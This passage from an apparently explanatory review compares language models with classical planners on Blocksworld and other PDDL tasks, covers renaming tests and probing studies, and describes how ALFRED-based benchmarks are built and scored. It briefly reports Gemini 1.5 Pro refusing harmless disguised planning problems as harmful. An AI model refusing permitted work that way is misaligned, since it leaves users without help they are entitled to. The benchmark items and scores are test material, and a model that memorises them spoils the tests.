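| Floortile (robots painting a floor pattern) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (an elevator carrying passengers) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (planetary rovers collecting data) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to set places) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
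| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering packages by vehicle) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most problems overall, 245 against 234 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini kept most of that score when Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string.

Newer language models have generally solved many more Blocksworld problems than older ones. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 45 problems and GPT-4.1 solved three. DeepSeek-R1 solved 19, GPT-5 solved 21, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28, about as many as the planners. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 35, one more than its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are best read as a lower bound on what language models can now do.

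The lead over the planners could be partly luck, since each model had one attempt and the gap was only five problems out of 45. Also, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu are general planners whose only information about blocks comes from the PDDL file. A short program that followed the basic recipe would have solved all 45 problems. Gemini often used the recipe too, although the prompt didn't include it. The Blocksworld result shows that a language model can bring a good method to a problem and carry it out accurately over hundreds of steps, while a general planner has to search.

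GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps. The length alone is impressive, since a model that got each step right 99.9% of the time would manage a plan that long less than one time in five. A fixed limit on the number of steps a language model can get right therefore did not cause the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed.

DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, which allows a more direct comparison. It failed completely on Apple's puzzle at 30 blocks but solved 19 of the problems here, probably partly because the unlimited table allows the basic recipe. Apple's three positions require a different method, which is less likely to appear in a model's training data.

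The planners still have a clear lead on some kinds of task. They solved all 45 elevator problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. On Rovers, LAMA solved 34 to Gemini's 16, and on Sokoban the best planner solved 22 to Gemini's 15. Transport was closer, at 33 to 30. Plan length can't fully explain these gaps. LAMA's longest plan has 1,194 steps on both Rovers and Blocksworld, but Gemini solved more than twice as many problems on Blocksworld as on Rovers. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners to use for each kind of task would have solved 253 problems, eight more than Gemini.

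Language models need far more computing resources than the planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and, when they succeeded, typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, over a hundred times the memory the planners were allowed, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. So there is little practical reason to use a language model on a problem that someone has already written in PDDL. Models are more attractive when nobody has written the problem down formally, but these tests don't cover that case.

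Corrêa and colleagues also left out optimal planning, where they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage.

### Whole plans and component skills

The evidence is mixed on whether models that can write valid plans with hundreds of steps are also good at the smaller skills that planning seems to require, such as working out which actions are possible or what an action changes.

GPT-4 was about as weak at the component skills of planning as at writing whole plans. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it correctly predicted the result of a sequence of actions in 31.8% of cases, slightly below the 34.3% of problems for which it wrote a valid plan. It judged plans correctly, with a correct reason for rejecting the bad ones, 58.6% of the time. When an unexpected event moved a block partway through a plan, it found a valid way to continue 48.1% of the time. It scored best on tests where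 it could copy an answer from the prompt. It solved 87% of problems that had the same start as the example and only part of the same goal, so that the example plan still worked.

*ACPBench* (2024) tests such skills more systematically. It uses PDDL descriptions of several kinds of task to generate questions about seven kinds of reasoning that efficient planning requires, and evaluates 22 language models and o1 on them. Its successor, *ACPBench Hard* (ICLR 2026), requires open-ended answers, such as a list of every action possible in a given state, and models scored poorly on it.

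A model can get these poor scores and still score well on whole plans, because writing a plan doesn't require all of these skills. When the hand is empty in Blocksworld, each tower allows one action, which is lifting its top block. If 100 blocks are spread out on the table, there are 100 possible actions, and a list that leaves one out is wrong. A plan needs only one possible action at each step, and a model can find it by following the recipe, without considering the others.

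A model that can't list the possible actions may still understand the rules, since people also overlook items in long lists of things they understand well. But the poor scores matter for problems that no simple method solves, where a planner has to compare alternatives and may miss the only route to the goal if it overlooks possible actions. This may be part of why models do worse on Sokoban, where boxes can be pushed but not pulled and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Testing the same models on both whole plans and component skills, one kind of task at a time, would help to show whether it is.

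## Do models work out their Blocksworld plans or recall them?

A high Blocksworld score doesn't show whether the model worked out its plans from the rules or drew on something it had seen in training. Most studies of this question disguise the problems and check whether the score changes. A few examine the model's internals instead.

### The recall argument

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues have long argued that ordinary language models plan by *approximate retrieval*, writing text that resembles what they have seen in similar contexts without tracking which block is where. Blocksworld would suit such a model well, because people have written a great deal about stacking things, and everyday English already implies that you have to pick something up before you can put it down.

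The Mystery Blocksworld test disguises the original problem by changing its words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". The prompt states all the rules, so a model that does much worse on the disguised problem than on the original cannot have been working only from the rules.

That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. A model could remember whole plans, which is conceivable in PlanBench because five blocks have only 501 arrangements. But it could also remember a method, such as putting every block on the table and building up from the bottom, and apply it to a problem it has never seen. It would still have to work out the steps, just as someone who solves an equation with a formula learned at school still has to do the calculation. The recall argument is a serious objection to a model that remembers plans or follows word associations, but a much weaker one to a model that remembers a method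 and carries it out correctly.

### Ordinary models and o1

The early results supported the argument. Valmeekam and colleagues found that no ordinary model solved even 5% of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 did best, solving 26 after seeing a worked example and one without an example. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the undisguised problems without an example and none of the disguised ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, presumably because the prompt was full of words like "attack" and "pain".

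Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether these models failed only because they didn't see that "attack" meant "pick up". They told GPT-4 how to translate the words back. Language models are good at translating, so if GPT-4 could also plan, it should have come close to its ordinary score of about 35%. It solved 10%, so unfamiliar vocabulary alone can't explain the result.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested another defence of the models, that they needed prompting to reason step by step, a technique known as *chain of thought*. The prompting helped only when the worked example matched the new problem so closely that the model could copy the pattern. The gains came from prompts written for a narrow class of problems, such as building a single stack from blocks that all start on the table, and faded once the stack was taller than those in the examples.

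o1-preview did far better. Without an example, it solved 317 of the 600 Mystery problems (52.8%). But the Mystery wording was already public and could have been in o1's training data, so Valmeekam and colleagues made a new version with random strings. o1-preview solved 37.3% of these, where earlier models had solved none.

The cause of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3% is unclear. o1-preview may have seen the Mystery wording before, or random strings may simply be harder to work with. The new prompt also changed more than the names, since it gave the rules and problems in PDDL instead of English. In a fuller version of the study, Valmeekam and colleagues report that o1-mini's score fell from 19.1% to 3.5% between the same two versions of the problems. In Logistics, the package-delivery task, they found that o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52% when they replaced the names with random strings.

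o1-preview took longer on disguised problems too. It averaged 40 seconds on ordinary Blocksworld, 83 on Mystery and 111 on random strings. It also got worse at recognising impossible problems, correctly identifying 16% of them with random strings, compared with 27% with ordinary words.

### Newer models under random names

Corrêa and colleagues repeated their whole comparison with every name replaced by a random string. They had generated the problems themselves, so no model could have seen the solutions. The table shows how many problems each model solved, out of 45 for Blocksworld and 360 across all eight kinds of task.

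| Model | Blocksworld, ordinary names | Blocksworld, random names | All tasks, ordinary names | All tasks, random names | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |

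The best classical planner still solved 234 problems overall, three more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the real names, GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, solved none of the 20 problems it had solved with them.

Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems with random names than with the original names. There is no obvious reason why random names should help, so this is probably luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three fewer, which could equally be luck, but DeepSeek-R1's fall from 19 to 3 is far too large to be luck.

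The Gemini models also show users some of their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the planning domain it had been given. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules, although every name was a random string. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use what it remembers about it, which the renaming was supposed to prevent.

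It never recognised the other four kinds of task (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner). On those it lost 4, 1, 1 and 1 problems, a total of 7 of the 141 it had solved with ordinary names, or 5%. On the four it did recognise, it had a net loss of 7, from 104 problems to 97, or about 7%. If recognition had kept its scores up, they should have fallen more on the unrecognised tasks, and they didn't. The comparison is rough, because the eight kinds of task differ in many other ways, and a model might use a memory without mentioning it in its reasoning.

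These results make the renaming test weaker evidence of both planning and recall. A high score on disguised Blocksworld no longer shows that a model worked from the rules alone, because it may have recognised the puzzle. Showing that requires tasks the model doesn't recognise, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on those four tasks are better evidence of planning than its Blocksworld score. A low score still shows that the names matter to the model, but possibly for reasons that have little to do with recall.

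### When the new names get in the way

The Mystery words remove the help that "pick up" and "stack" provide, and they add meanings unrelated to the problem. Irrelevant meanings can interfere with people's answers too. For example, people have trouble naming the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue, even though they know what blue is.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by testing many sets of names for the same problems. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 96% of 300 four-block problems with ordinary words and 35% with the original Mystery words. With 14 new sets of names, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%.

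Scores were lowest when the new names made sense together, such as "plant" and "harvest", "open" and "close", or the stages of a court case. Incoherent mixtures of words and abstract philosophical terms lowered scores less. If scores fell only because the familiar words were gone, all these sets should have been about equally bad, since none mentions blocks. The usual meanings of the new names seem harder to ignore when the names fit together.

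One of the sets used random strings, and QwQ-32B's reasoning explicitly identified the problem as Blocksworld. The model then needed only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other disguises. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as a sign that a version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the training data, which would make the random strings a contaminated test for this model. They found no such recognition with the other names.

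In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) tested how much the choice of names matters by changing only the names in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, 56% when the names were random English words and 33% when they were chosen to mislead it. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 92%, 44% and 40% respectively. Both are reasoning models from 2025 that had looked fairly robust to renaming, though neither is among the strongest now.

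Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each misleading name meant. It got most of them right, somewhat less reliably for Blocksworld than for a simpler task of walking to an object on a grid. When they rewrote the grid task with the model's guesses, it planned well again. So the model could work out the names and could plan once it had them, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. GPT-4's failure was different, because it couldn't plan even when it was given the translation.

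In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the names of actions and facts in 40 small Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older ordinary model, solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40% respectively. The problems and the prompt format stayed the same, which avoids a problem with PlanBench, whose disguised prompt also explains the rules differently. With only 40 problems, the true score at each level could be about 14 points higher or lower, so the overall decline is more reliable than the change from one level to the next. The model never refused to answer. Its extra failures were badly formed actions and actions that were impossible at that point in the plan.

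Renaming also tends to make reasoning models write more. QwQ-32B wrote about 3,600 tokens for an ordinary problem and 16,000 for a Mystery one. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, misleading names roughly doubled the length of DeepSeek-R1's answers to Blocksworld problems, but somewhat shortened its answers to the grid task. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a paper on robot planning, the Mystery words were the hardest of four versions for Qwen3-32B and made its reasoning longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on disguised problems, so some of its losses may come from running out of room. These results fit better with a model that has to work out what the words mean, before or while it plans, than with one that looks up a stored answer.

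### Shortest plans for very large problems

Plan length offers another way to study the question. The basic recipe often gives a much longer plan than necessary, so a model that finds the shortest plan for a large new problem must be doing more than applying the recipe.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, published in April 2026. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the PDDL rules, one solved example and a new problem. In symbols, the length of the shortest plan in most of their problems is

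$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,d(b) + 2\,(|T| - 1),$$

where $T$ is the set of goal blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of goal block $b$ at the start.

One problem had 104 towers of five to eight blocks, with one goal block in each, and the goal was to stack all 104 goal blocks. Stacking them takes $2 \times 103 = 206$ actions. Removing the 280 blocks on top of them takes another 560, so the shortest plan has 766 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found a valid plan of exactly that length. The basic recipe would have needed around 1,350 actions, assuming an average tower of six and a half blocks.

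The table shows the results for the four ways of making the problems larger, with the classical planner LAMA for comparison. When only tower height increased, the goal involved a single block.

| What grows | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro: valid plans | Gemini 3 Pro: shortest plans | LAMA: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
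| Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

The researchers conclude that the model tracks the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". This conclusion applies only to the 61 of 174 problems the model solved. It holds for the first and last rows, where all 29 valid plans were the shortest possible. On the set with one goal block per tower, five of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, including one with 456 steps when 268 were enough.

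The paper's success rates are also inconsistent. The main text gives about 58% for both one and two goal blocks per tower, but the detailed results give 14 of 43 (33%) and 18 of 50 (36%). The 58% is probably a mistake, because the main text's figures for shortest plans, 21% and 10%, match the detailed results. All these percentages depend on how large the researchers chose to make the problems, so the model's performance at a given size is more informative. When everything grew together, the model found the shortest plan for every problem up to 422 steps and for only one after that.

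The comparison with classical planners is less favourable to the model than it looks, because the DeepMind researchers gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem. When Corrêa and colleagues gave one of them, LAMA, 30 minutes per problem, it solved 28 of their 45 Blocksworld problems. The other planner, which guarantees the shortest plan, solved almost nothing in 60 seconds. Nobody has reported how either planner would do on the DeepMind problems with more time.

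Most of the problems also have no deadlocks, so the model can clear the towers one after another, and Gupta and Nau's simple procedure would find the shortest plan too. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, which made the order of moves matter, Gemini's plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary, and only five of the 50 were the shortest possible. The model apparently has a good method for independent towers but uses a wasteful one when the towers interact.

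Still, the model did not recall these plans, and its reasoning suggests that it worked through the problems in order. In the 50-block problem where b3 has to go on b16, the facts are in scrambled order. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model first traced the blocks above b3 one by one (b37, b14, b15, b46, b50, b26 and b34), then those above b16, and then listed the moves. For the plans it got right, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step, whether the plan was short or long, as one would expect from a model that works in this way. However, Google shows users only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out or tidy up what the model did.

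Many of the failures look like slips in carrying out the right method. On tall towers, at least ten of the invalid plans had exactly as many steps as the shortest valid plan. A model that had lost track of the problem altogether would be unlikely to produce the right length so often. But on towers of more than about 600 blocks, some answers failed completely, with 55 steps where 1,321 were needed.

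Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on the network version of the problems, which never mentions blocks. When the towers grew taller, it solved 14 problems as a network and 13 as blocks. When everything grew together, it solved 14 as a network and 16 as blocks. It solved some problems only as blocks and others only as a network, which again looks more like occasional slips than a dependence on the word "block". This is further evidence that the best models don't need familiar wording, though it can't rule out recognition, because a model that notices the resemblance to Blocksworld can use the same method.

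### What is going on inside the models

Scores and written reasoning are indirect evidence, so some researchers have checked whether a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, contain a description of the blocks.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma 2, on thousands of Blocksworld plans until it solved nearly all new problems with three to five blocks. They then built *probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict a fact about the problem from the model's activations alone. If a probe succeeds on plans it was not trained on, the activations must contain that fact in a form that is easy to extract.

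The probes predicted almost perfectly whether a proposed next action was possible. They also detected whether the hand was empty, but they were poor at identifying which block was on which, which makes up most of a Blocksworld state. Part of the difference may come from training the probes, since rare facts are harder to train on. The hand is empty about half the time, while any particular block is rarely on any other particular block.

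Emami and colleagues also tested whether the model's choices reflected this knowledge. They stopped it at a random point in a plan and compared the probabilities it assigned to all actions, possible or not. A model that used the rules to rule out actions would give every possible action a higher probability than any impossible one. The model did this in only 9% of cases when trained on efficient plans from a classical planner, but in 80% when trained on random sequences of possible actions.

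This makes sense if training on good plans teaches a model which action is good. Those plans never include impossible actions or possible but pointless ones, so training does little to make the model treat the two differently. This may also help explain why models that write good plans can be bad at listing all the actions available to them.

Information about which actions are possible was not enough for planning either. On problems with 6 to 10 blocks, the model trained on random sequences never reached the goal, although more than half of its plans contained only possible actions. The model trained on efficient plans reached the goal in 59% of six-block problems and 6% of ten-block problems. Probes could still tell possible from impossible actions in both models, so the information was present even when it didn't help the model plan. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish whether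 a model uses the information.

Kharlapenko and colleagues went further and changed the activations to see the effect. They first tracked how QwQ-32B represented each action while it reasoned about disguised problems. At the start, its representation of "attack", which stood for "pick up" in one disguise, had little in common with its representation of the word that meant "pick up" in another. Over about the first 7,000 tokens, the two became much more alike, while the representations of different actions moved apart. Around that point, the model usually stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans.

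They then took representations from late in successful attempts and mixed them into the activations early in attempts at other problems. This raised accuracy slightly on average and by about ten percentage points at best. The gains were largest when they averaged the representations over all the disguises, which keeps the action's role and cancels out the particular word. Random changes to the early layers also helped a little, perhaps by disrupting the words' misleading meanings. This is modest evidence, from one model and one kind of problem, that the model gradually forms a concept of "the action that lifts a block from the table" and that this concept helps it plan.

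Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B's reasoning to the ordinary model it was built from, and that model adapted in almost the same way. Learning what "attack" means from context therefore doesn't seem to be unique to reasoning models. The researchers suggest that reasoning models benefit because they write enough text to adapt to the new meanings. If so, ordinary models may have scored near zero on Mystery Blocksworld partly because they answered before they had adapted.

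## How are ALFRED and the tests derived from it built?

Unlike a model that reads a Blocksworld prompt, an ALFRED agent has to get much of the information it needs by looking around the room or from what it learned in training. Research groups that adapted ALFRED for language models each removed some of these difficulties, but not the same ones, so two ALFRED scores may measure quite different abilities.

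### Rooms, demonstrations and instructions

ALFRED runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, and uses 30 kitchens, 30 bedrooms, 30 bathrooms and 30 living rooms. The tasks involve 58 kinds of object and 26 kinds of *receptacle*, meaning anything that can hold an object, such as a shelf, a sink or a fridge. Objects of the same kind can look different. For example, there are 30 different apples.

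ALFRED has seven types of task. In Pick & Place, the agent moves one object to a given place, and in Pick Two & Place it moves two of the same kind. In Stack & Place, it puts an object into a movable container, such as a spoon into a bowl, and then moves both. In Clean & Place, Heat & Place and Cool & Place, it washes, heats or chills an object before placing it. In Examine in Light, it holds an object and switches on a lamp.

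To create a task, Shridhar and colleagues chose a task type, an object, a destination and a room, for example heating a potato and putting it on the counter in kitchen 8. They favoured objects and rooms that were still rare in the collection, so that an agent couldn't do well by ignoring the instruction and always doing the most common chore. For each of 2,685 combinations they made three demonstrations, each with the agent and objects in new random positions (within common-sense limits, so a fork could start in a drawer but an apple could not). A classical planner, which was given the location of everything in the room, worked out the solutions. They discarded any attempt that went wrong in the simulator, for instance because the agent opened a door onto itself. This left 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 actions each.

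After making the demonstrations, Shridhar and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to watch a video of one and tell a "smart robot" how to do the same. Each person wrote a one-sentence goal, such as "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter", and an instruction for each stage, such as walking to the table or picking up the knife. At least three people described each demonstration, which produced 25,743 sets of directions. Other workers then compared the three descriptions of each demonstration, without the video, and said which one, if any, didn't match the others. If most of these workers picked the same description, someone else wrote a replacement.

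### What the agent sees and does

An ALFRED agent chooses from 13 actions. Five move the agent forward, turn it or tilt its camera. Seven handle objects: Pickup, Put, Open, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff and Slice. The last is Stop, which ends the attempt.

When the agent marks an object's pixels, the simulator acts on the object whose outline best matches the marked area. The agent therefore has to locate an apple in front of it, as a real robot would, instead of just naming it. The simulator ends the attempt after 1,000 actions or more than ten failed ones, such as walking into a wall or trying to pick up a countertop.

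Shridhar and colleagues also wanted to know whether agents had merely learned what particular rooms look like. They used 108 rooms for training. One part of the final test gives the agent new tasks in rooms it has already seen, and the other uses eight rooms it has never seen. Researchers use the remaining four as unfamiliar rooms while developing an agent. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar rooms matters less for a language model that reads text and has had no ALFRED training.

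### Scoring one task

A *goal condition* is one fact that must be true in the final state of a task. The main measure is the *success rate*, the share of tasks in which every goal condition is met when the attempt ends. The second measure gives partial credit by computing the share of goal conditions the agent met in each task and averaging it over all tasks. ALFRED tasks have 2.55 goal conditions on average.

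The paper on ALFWorld lists three conditions for putting a hot potato on the countertop. On the same pattern, "put a heated apple in the fridge" requires that

1. an apple is hot,
2. an apple is in the fridge, and
3. the same apple is both hot and in the fridge.

Both measures also have a version weighted by path length. If the score is $s$, the demonstration took $L^*$ actions and the agent took $L$, the weighted score is

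$$s \times \frac{L^*}{\max(L^*, L)}.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half the credit, and one that takes fewer gets no bonus. Suppose that the demonstration for the apple task took 50 actions. Three attempts would score as follows:

| Attempt | Actions | Full success | Goal conditions met | Weighted success | Weighted goal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
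| Heats an apple and puts it in the fridge | 80 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Heats one apple, puts a different, cold one in the fridge | 100 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Puts a cold apple in the fridge | 40 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last two attempts get the same weighted score, although the second agent worked out that it had to heat something and the third did not. The weighting is also a little unfair to any agent that has to look for the apple, because the planner never had to search. An agent that opens three cupboards first loses credit for a search it could not have avoided.

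Partial credit can overstate an agent's ability, because some goal conditions are easy to meet by accident. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent without showing it the instructions, and it still met 5 to 7% of goal conditions on average while completing almost no tasks.

### ALFWorld: the same rooms in text

Most later versions of ALFRED are simpler to run or easier to score, although DialFRED and TEACh add dialogue with a person. ALFWorld, the text version, appeared within a year of ALFRED. Its program keeps a list of facts about the room in PDDL, for example that the microwave is closed and contains a mug. When the agent types a command, the program updates the facts and fills in a sentence template to report the result.

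Shridhar and colleagues kept six of the seven task types. They left out tasks that involve slicing or movable containers, which removes Stack & Place. They also dropped the step-by-step directions, so the agent gets only the goal, which is usually generated from a template. For the apple, the goal would be either "put a hot apple in fridge" or "heat some apple and put it in fridge", with equal probability. A harder option uses the goals people wrote for ALFRED, which contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that never occur in the templates, including a few misspellings such as "cheair".

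If a command fails, the text world returns only "Nothing happens", without a reason. It also doesn't account for size, so an agent can put a large pot into a small microwave, which would fail in the image version.

There are 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones. The game ends with the message "You won!" as soon as the goal is met, whereas an ALFRED agent has to decide for itself when it has finished.

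### LoTa-Bench: automatic scoring for language models

To avoid the need for human judges, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *LoTa-Bench*, connected language models to the ALFRED simulator and compared the final state with the goal conditions automatically. (A second half of the benchmark does the same in VirtualHome, the simulator that Huang and colleagues used.)

The model can choose only from 214 skills, such as "find an apple" or "open the fridge". As the model writes its answer one token at a time, the software blocks any token that would not lead to a permitted skill. The software then adds the chosen skill to the prompt, and the model chooses the next one, until it chooses "done" or reaches a length limit. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 didn't allow this kind of control, so Choi and colleagues showed GPT-4 the list of skills and let it write the whole plan. GPT-4's score is therefore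 not strictly comparable with the others.

In the basic version, the model sees no images and isn't told whether its actions worked, but its skills simplify the task. "Find an apple" takes the agent directly to the nearest apple, and "put down" leaves the object on whatever receptacle the agent visited last. Because "find" always goes to the nearest object of a kind, the agent can't choose a second one, so Choi and colleagues had to leave out Pick Two & Place. They ran most experiments on 208 tasks, all in familiar rooms.

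### EB-ALFRED: images and six sets of instructions

EB-ALFRED is built on LoTa-Bench's version of the simulator. Yang and colleagues brought back the camera images and numbered duplicate objects, such as "Cabinet_2", so that all seven task types are possible again. The eight skill types are fixed (find, pick up, put down, open, close, turn on, turn off and slice), but the objects depend on the room, so the full list has between 171 and 298 entries. The prompt also includes a ninth skill, "drop", which lets go of an object without placing it anywhere in particular, with an instruction not to use it in place of "put down".

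At each turn, the model receives the current image, the list of skills, its past actions and the simulator's feedback, and returns the numbers of up to 20 actions. The attempt ends when the goal is met, after 30 actions, after more than ten invalid actions, or when the model returns an empty plan because it has wrongly judged the task complete.

The 300 tasks form six sets of 50:

| Set | How Yang and colleagues made it | Example |
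|---|---|---|
| Base | Tasks whose demonstration has fewer than 15 steps, with clearer wording | Put washed lettuce in the refrigerator |
| Common sense | Mostly base tasks, which GPT-4o rewrote to describe things without naming them | The refrigerator becomes something that keeps food fresh for days |
| Complex | Mostly base tasks, to which GPT-4o added relevant or irrelevant context | The lettuce task plus a remark about recipe ideas |
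| Visual | ALFRED tasks whose wording mentions colour or shape | Put a knife in a blue container on the black table |
| Spatial | ALFRED tasks whose wording mentions relative position | Put two spray bottles in the cabinet under the sink |
| Long | Tasks whose demonstration has more than 15 steps | Slice an apple, heat a slice and put it on the table |

The first three sets are closely related, so comparing scores on them gives some indication of how much the wording matters. The other three contain different tasks, so a lower score on the spatial set than on the base set could come from harder chores as well as from the wording. Yang and colleagues' example for the long set lists the stages in order, from picking up the knife to putting the apple slice on the table, so a model following it has many steps to carry out but less planning to do.

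### One apple in three tests

Suppose the task is to put a heated apple in the fridge, and the apple is on a countertop.

| | ALFRED | ALFWorld | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The goal and a person's directions for each stage | The goal, usually from a template | The goal, worded in the style of one of the six sets |
| Reaching the apple | Many small moves and turns | "go to countertop 1", or somewhere else if there is no apple there | "find an Apple" |
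| Picking it up | Pickup, with the apple's pixels marked | "take apple 1 from countertop 1" | "pick up the Apple" |
| Heating it | Open the microwave, put the apple in, close it, switch it on and off, open it, take the apple out | "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" | The same stages as in ALFRED, each as a skill |
| After a failed action | The next camera image | "Nothing happens" | A written reply, often with the reason |

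To heat an apple and put it in the fridge, an ALFWorld agent needs seven commands if it tries the right countertop first: go to the countertop, take the apple, go to the microwave, heat the apple, go to the fridge, open it and put the apple in. The same task takes about 15 skills in EB-ALFRED, because the agent has to operate the microwave and pick the apple up again afterwards. In ALFRED, it takes dozens of actions.

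ALFRED is therefore mainly a test of seeing and moving. The agent has to recognise an apple from an unfamiliar angle, find its way without a map and outline the apple accurately, but people's directions supply much of the plan. In ALFWorld, the agent has to search sensibly and remember where it has looked, but it doesn't need to know how to operate a microwave. In EB-ALFRED, by contrast, the "find" action does most of the searching, but the model has to get the order of the kitchen steps right and recover when an action fails. For example, if the apple is in a closed fridge, the model has to open the fridge before picking up the apple.

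### When the instruction and the checker disagree

In ALFRED, the agent reads a goal written by a person who watched a video, but the scoring program checks goal conditions that come from the task the researchers gave the planner. The written goal and the conditions don't always match.

One example in Shridhar and colleagues' paper is a Clean & Place task that ends with a clean cloth on a shelf. Three people described it, and all three descriptions passed the side-by-side check. One person wrote "Put a clean rag on the top shelf of a barred rack", another wrote only "Clean a red cloth", and the third described washing a pink towel and putting it back on the shelf. An agent that washed the cloth and left it by the sink would meet the second person's goal as written but fail the task. The simulator treats cloths and hand towels as separate kinds of object, so an agent that takes the third person's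 "towel" literally may wash the wrong thing.

Such gaps mattered less in the original ALFRED, where the second person's directions also specify that the cloth belongs on the drying rack. LoTa-Bench and EB-ALFRED give the model only the goal. ALFWorld mostly avoids the problem because its templates always name the object and the destination.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of three other simulated robot benchmarks, calls this kind of fault an "unstated requirement", meaning that the checker tests for a condition that isn't in the instruction. It calls the opposite fault a "missing condition", meaning that the checker doesn't test for something that is in the instruction.

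Choi and colleagues attributed 19 (12%) of GPT-3's 162 failed tasks to ambiguous or incorrect instructions, such as one that called a cup a glass. They attributed another ten to the model, including some where it chose the wrong kind of lamp when the instruction said only "lamp". That seems harsh, since either kind would fit the instruction. Even without those ten, the 19 failures are about 9% of all 208 tasks, so a model that planned perfectly might still fail up to one task in eleven because of the instructions. Bad instructions can account for a larger share of failures elsewhere. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for the physical world, another study traced 98 of one agent's 413 failures (about 24%) to criteria that the instruction left out or contradicted.

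The same mismatch affects LoTa-Bench's prompts, which include solved examples from ALFRED's training data. In one, the instruction is to put a spoon in the sink, but the plan uses a ladle. In another, the instruction mentions "a pan with a spoon in it", but the plan uses a pot. In a third, the instruction is to move a bowl to the shelf, but the plan is to heat a cup in the microwave and put it on the shelf. A model may learn from these examples not to take instructions too literally, which is probably unintended.

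Yang and colleagues corrected many instructions by hand, including some that had "potato" where the task needed a tomato. GPT-4o then rewrote instructions for the common-sense and complex sets, and rewriting can introduce new errors. *Faster and Better?* (2026), which found 22 bugs in seven other robot benchmarks, notes that a language model can change the meaning of a task when it varies the wording. Some instructions in those benchmarks omit requirements that the checker still enforces.

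### Simulator faults

In LoTa-Bench's simulator, "put down" sometimes placed an object on top of the sink instead of in it, so an agent could take the right action and still fail the task. Yang and colleagues found and corrected this error for EB-ALFRED, but the published LoTa-Bench scores come from the earlier version.

Other faults help the agent. Choi and colleagues note that ALFRED counts an object as clean once it has been in water in a sink, which most people would not consider enough to clean a plate.

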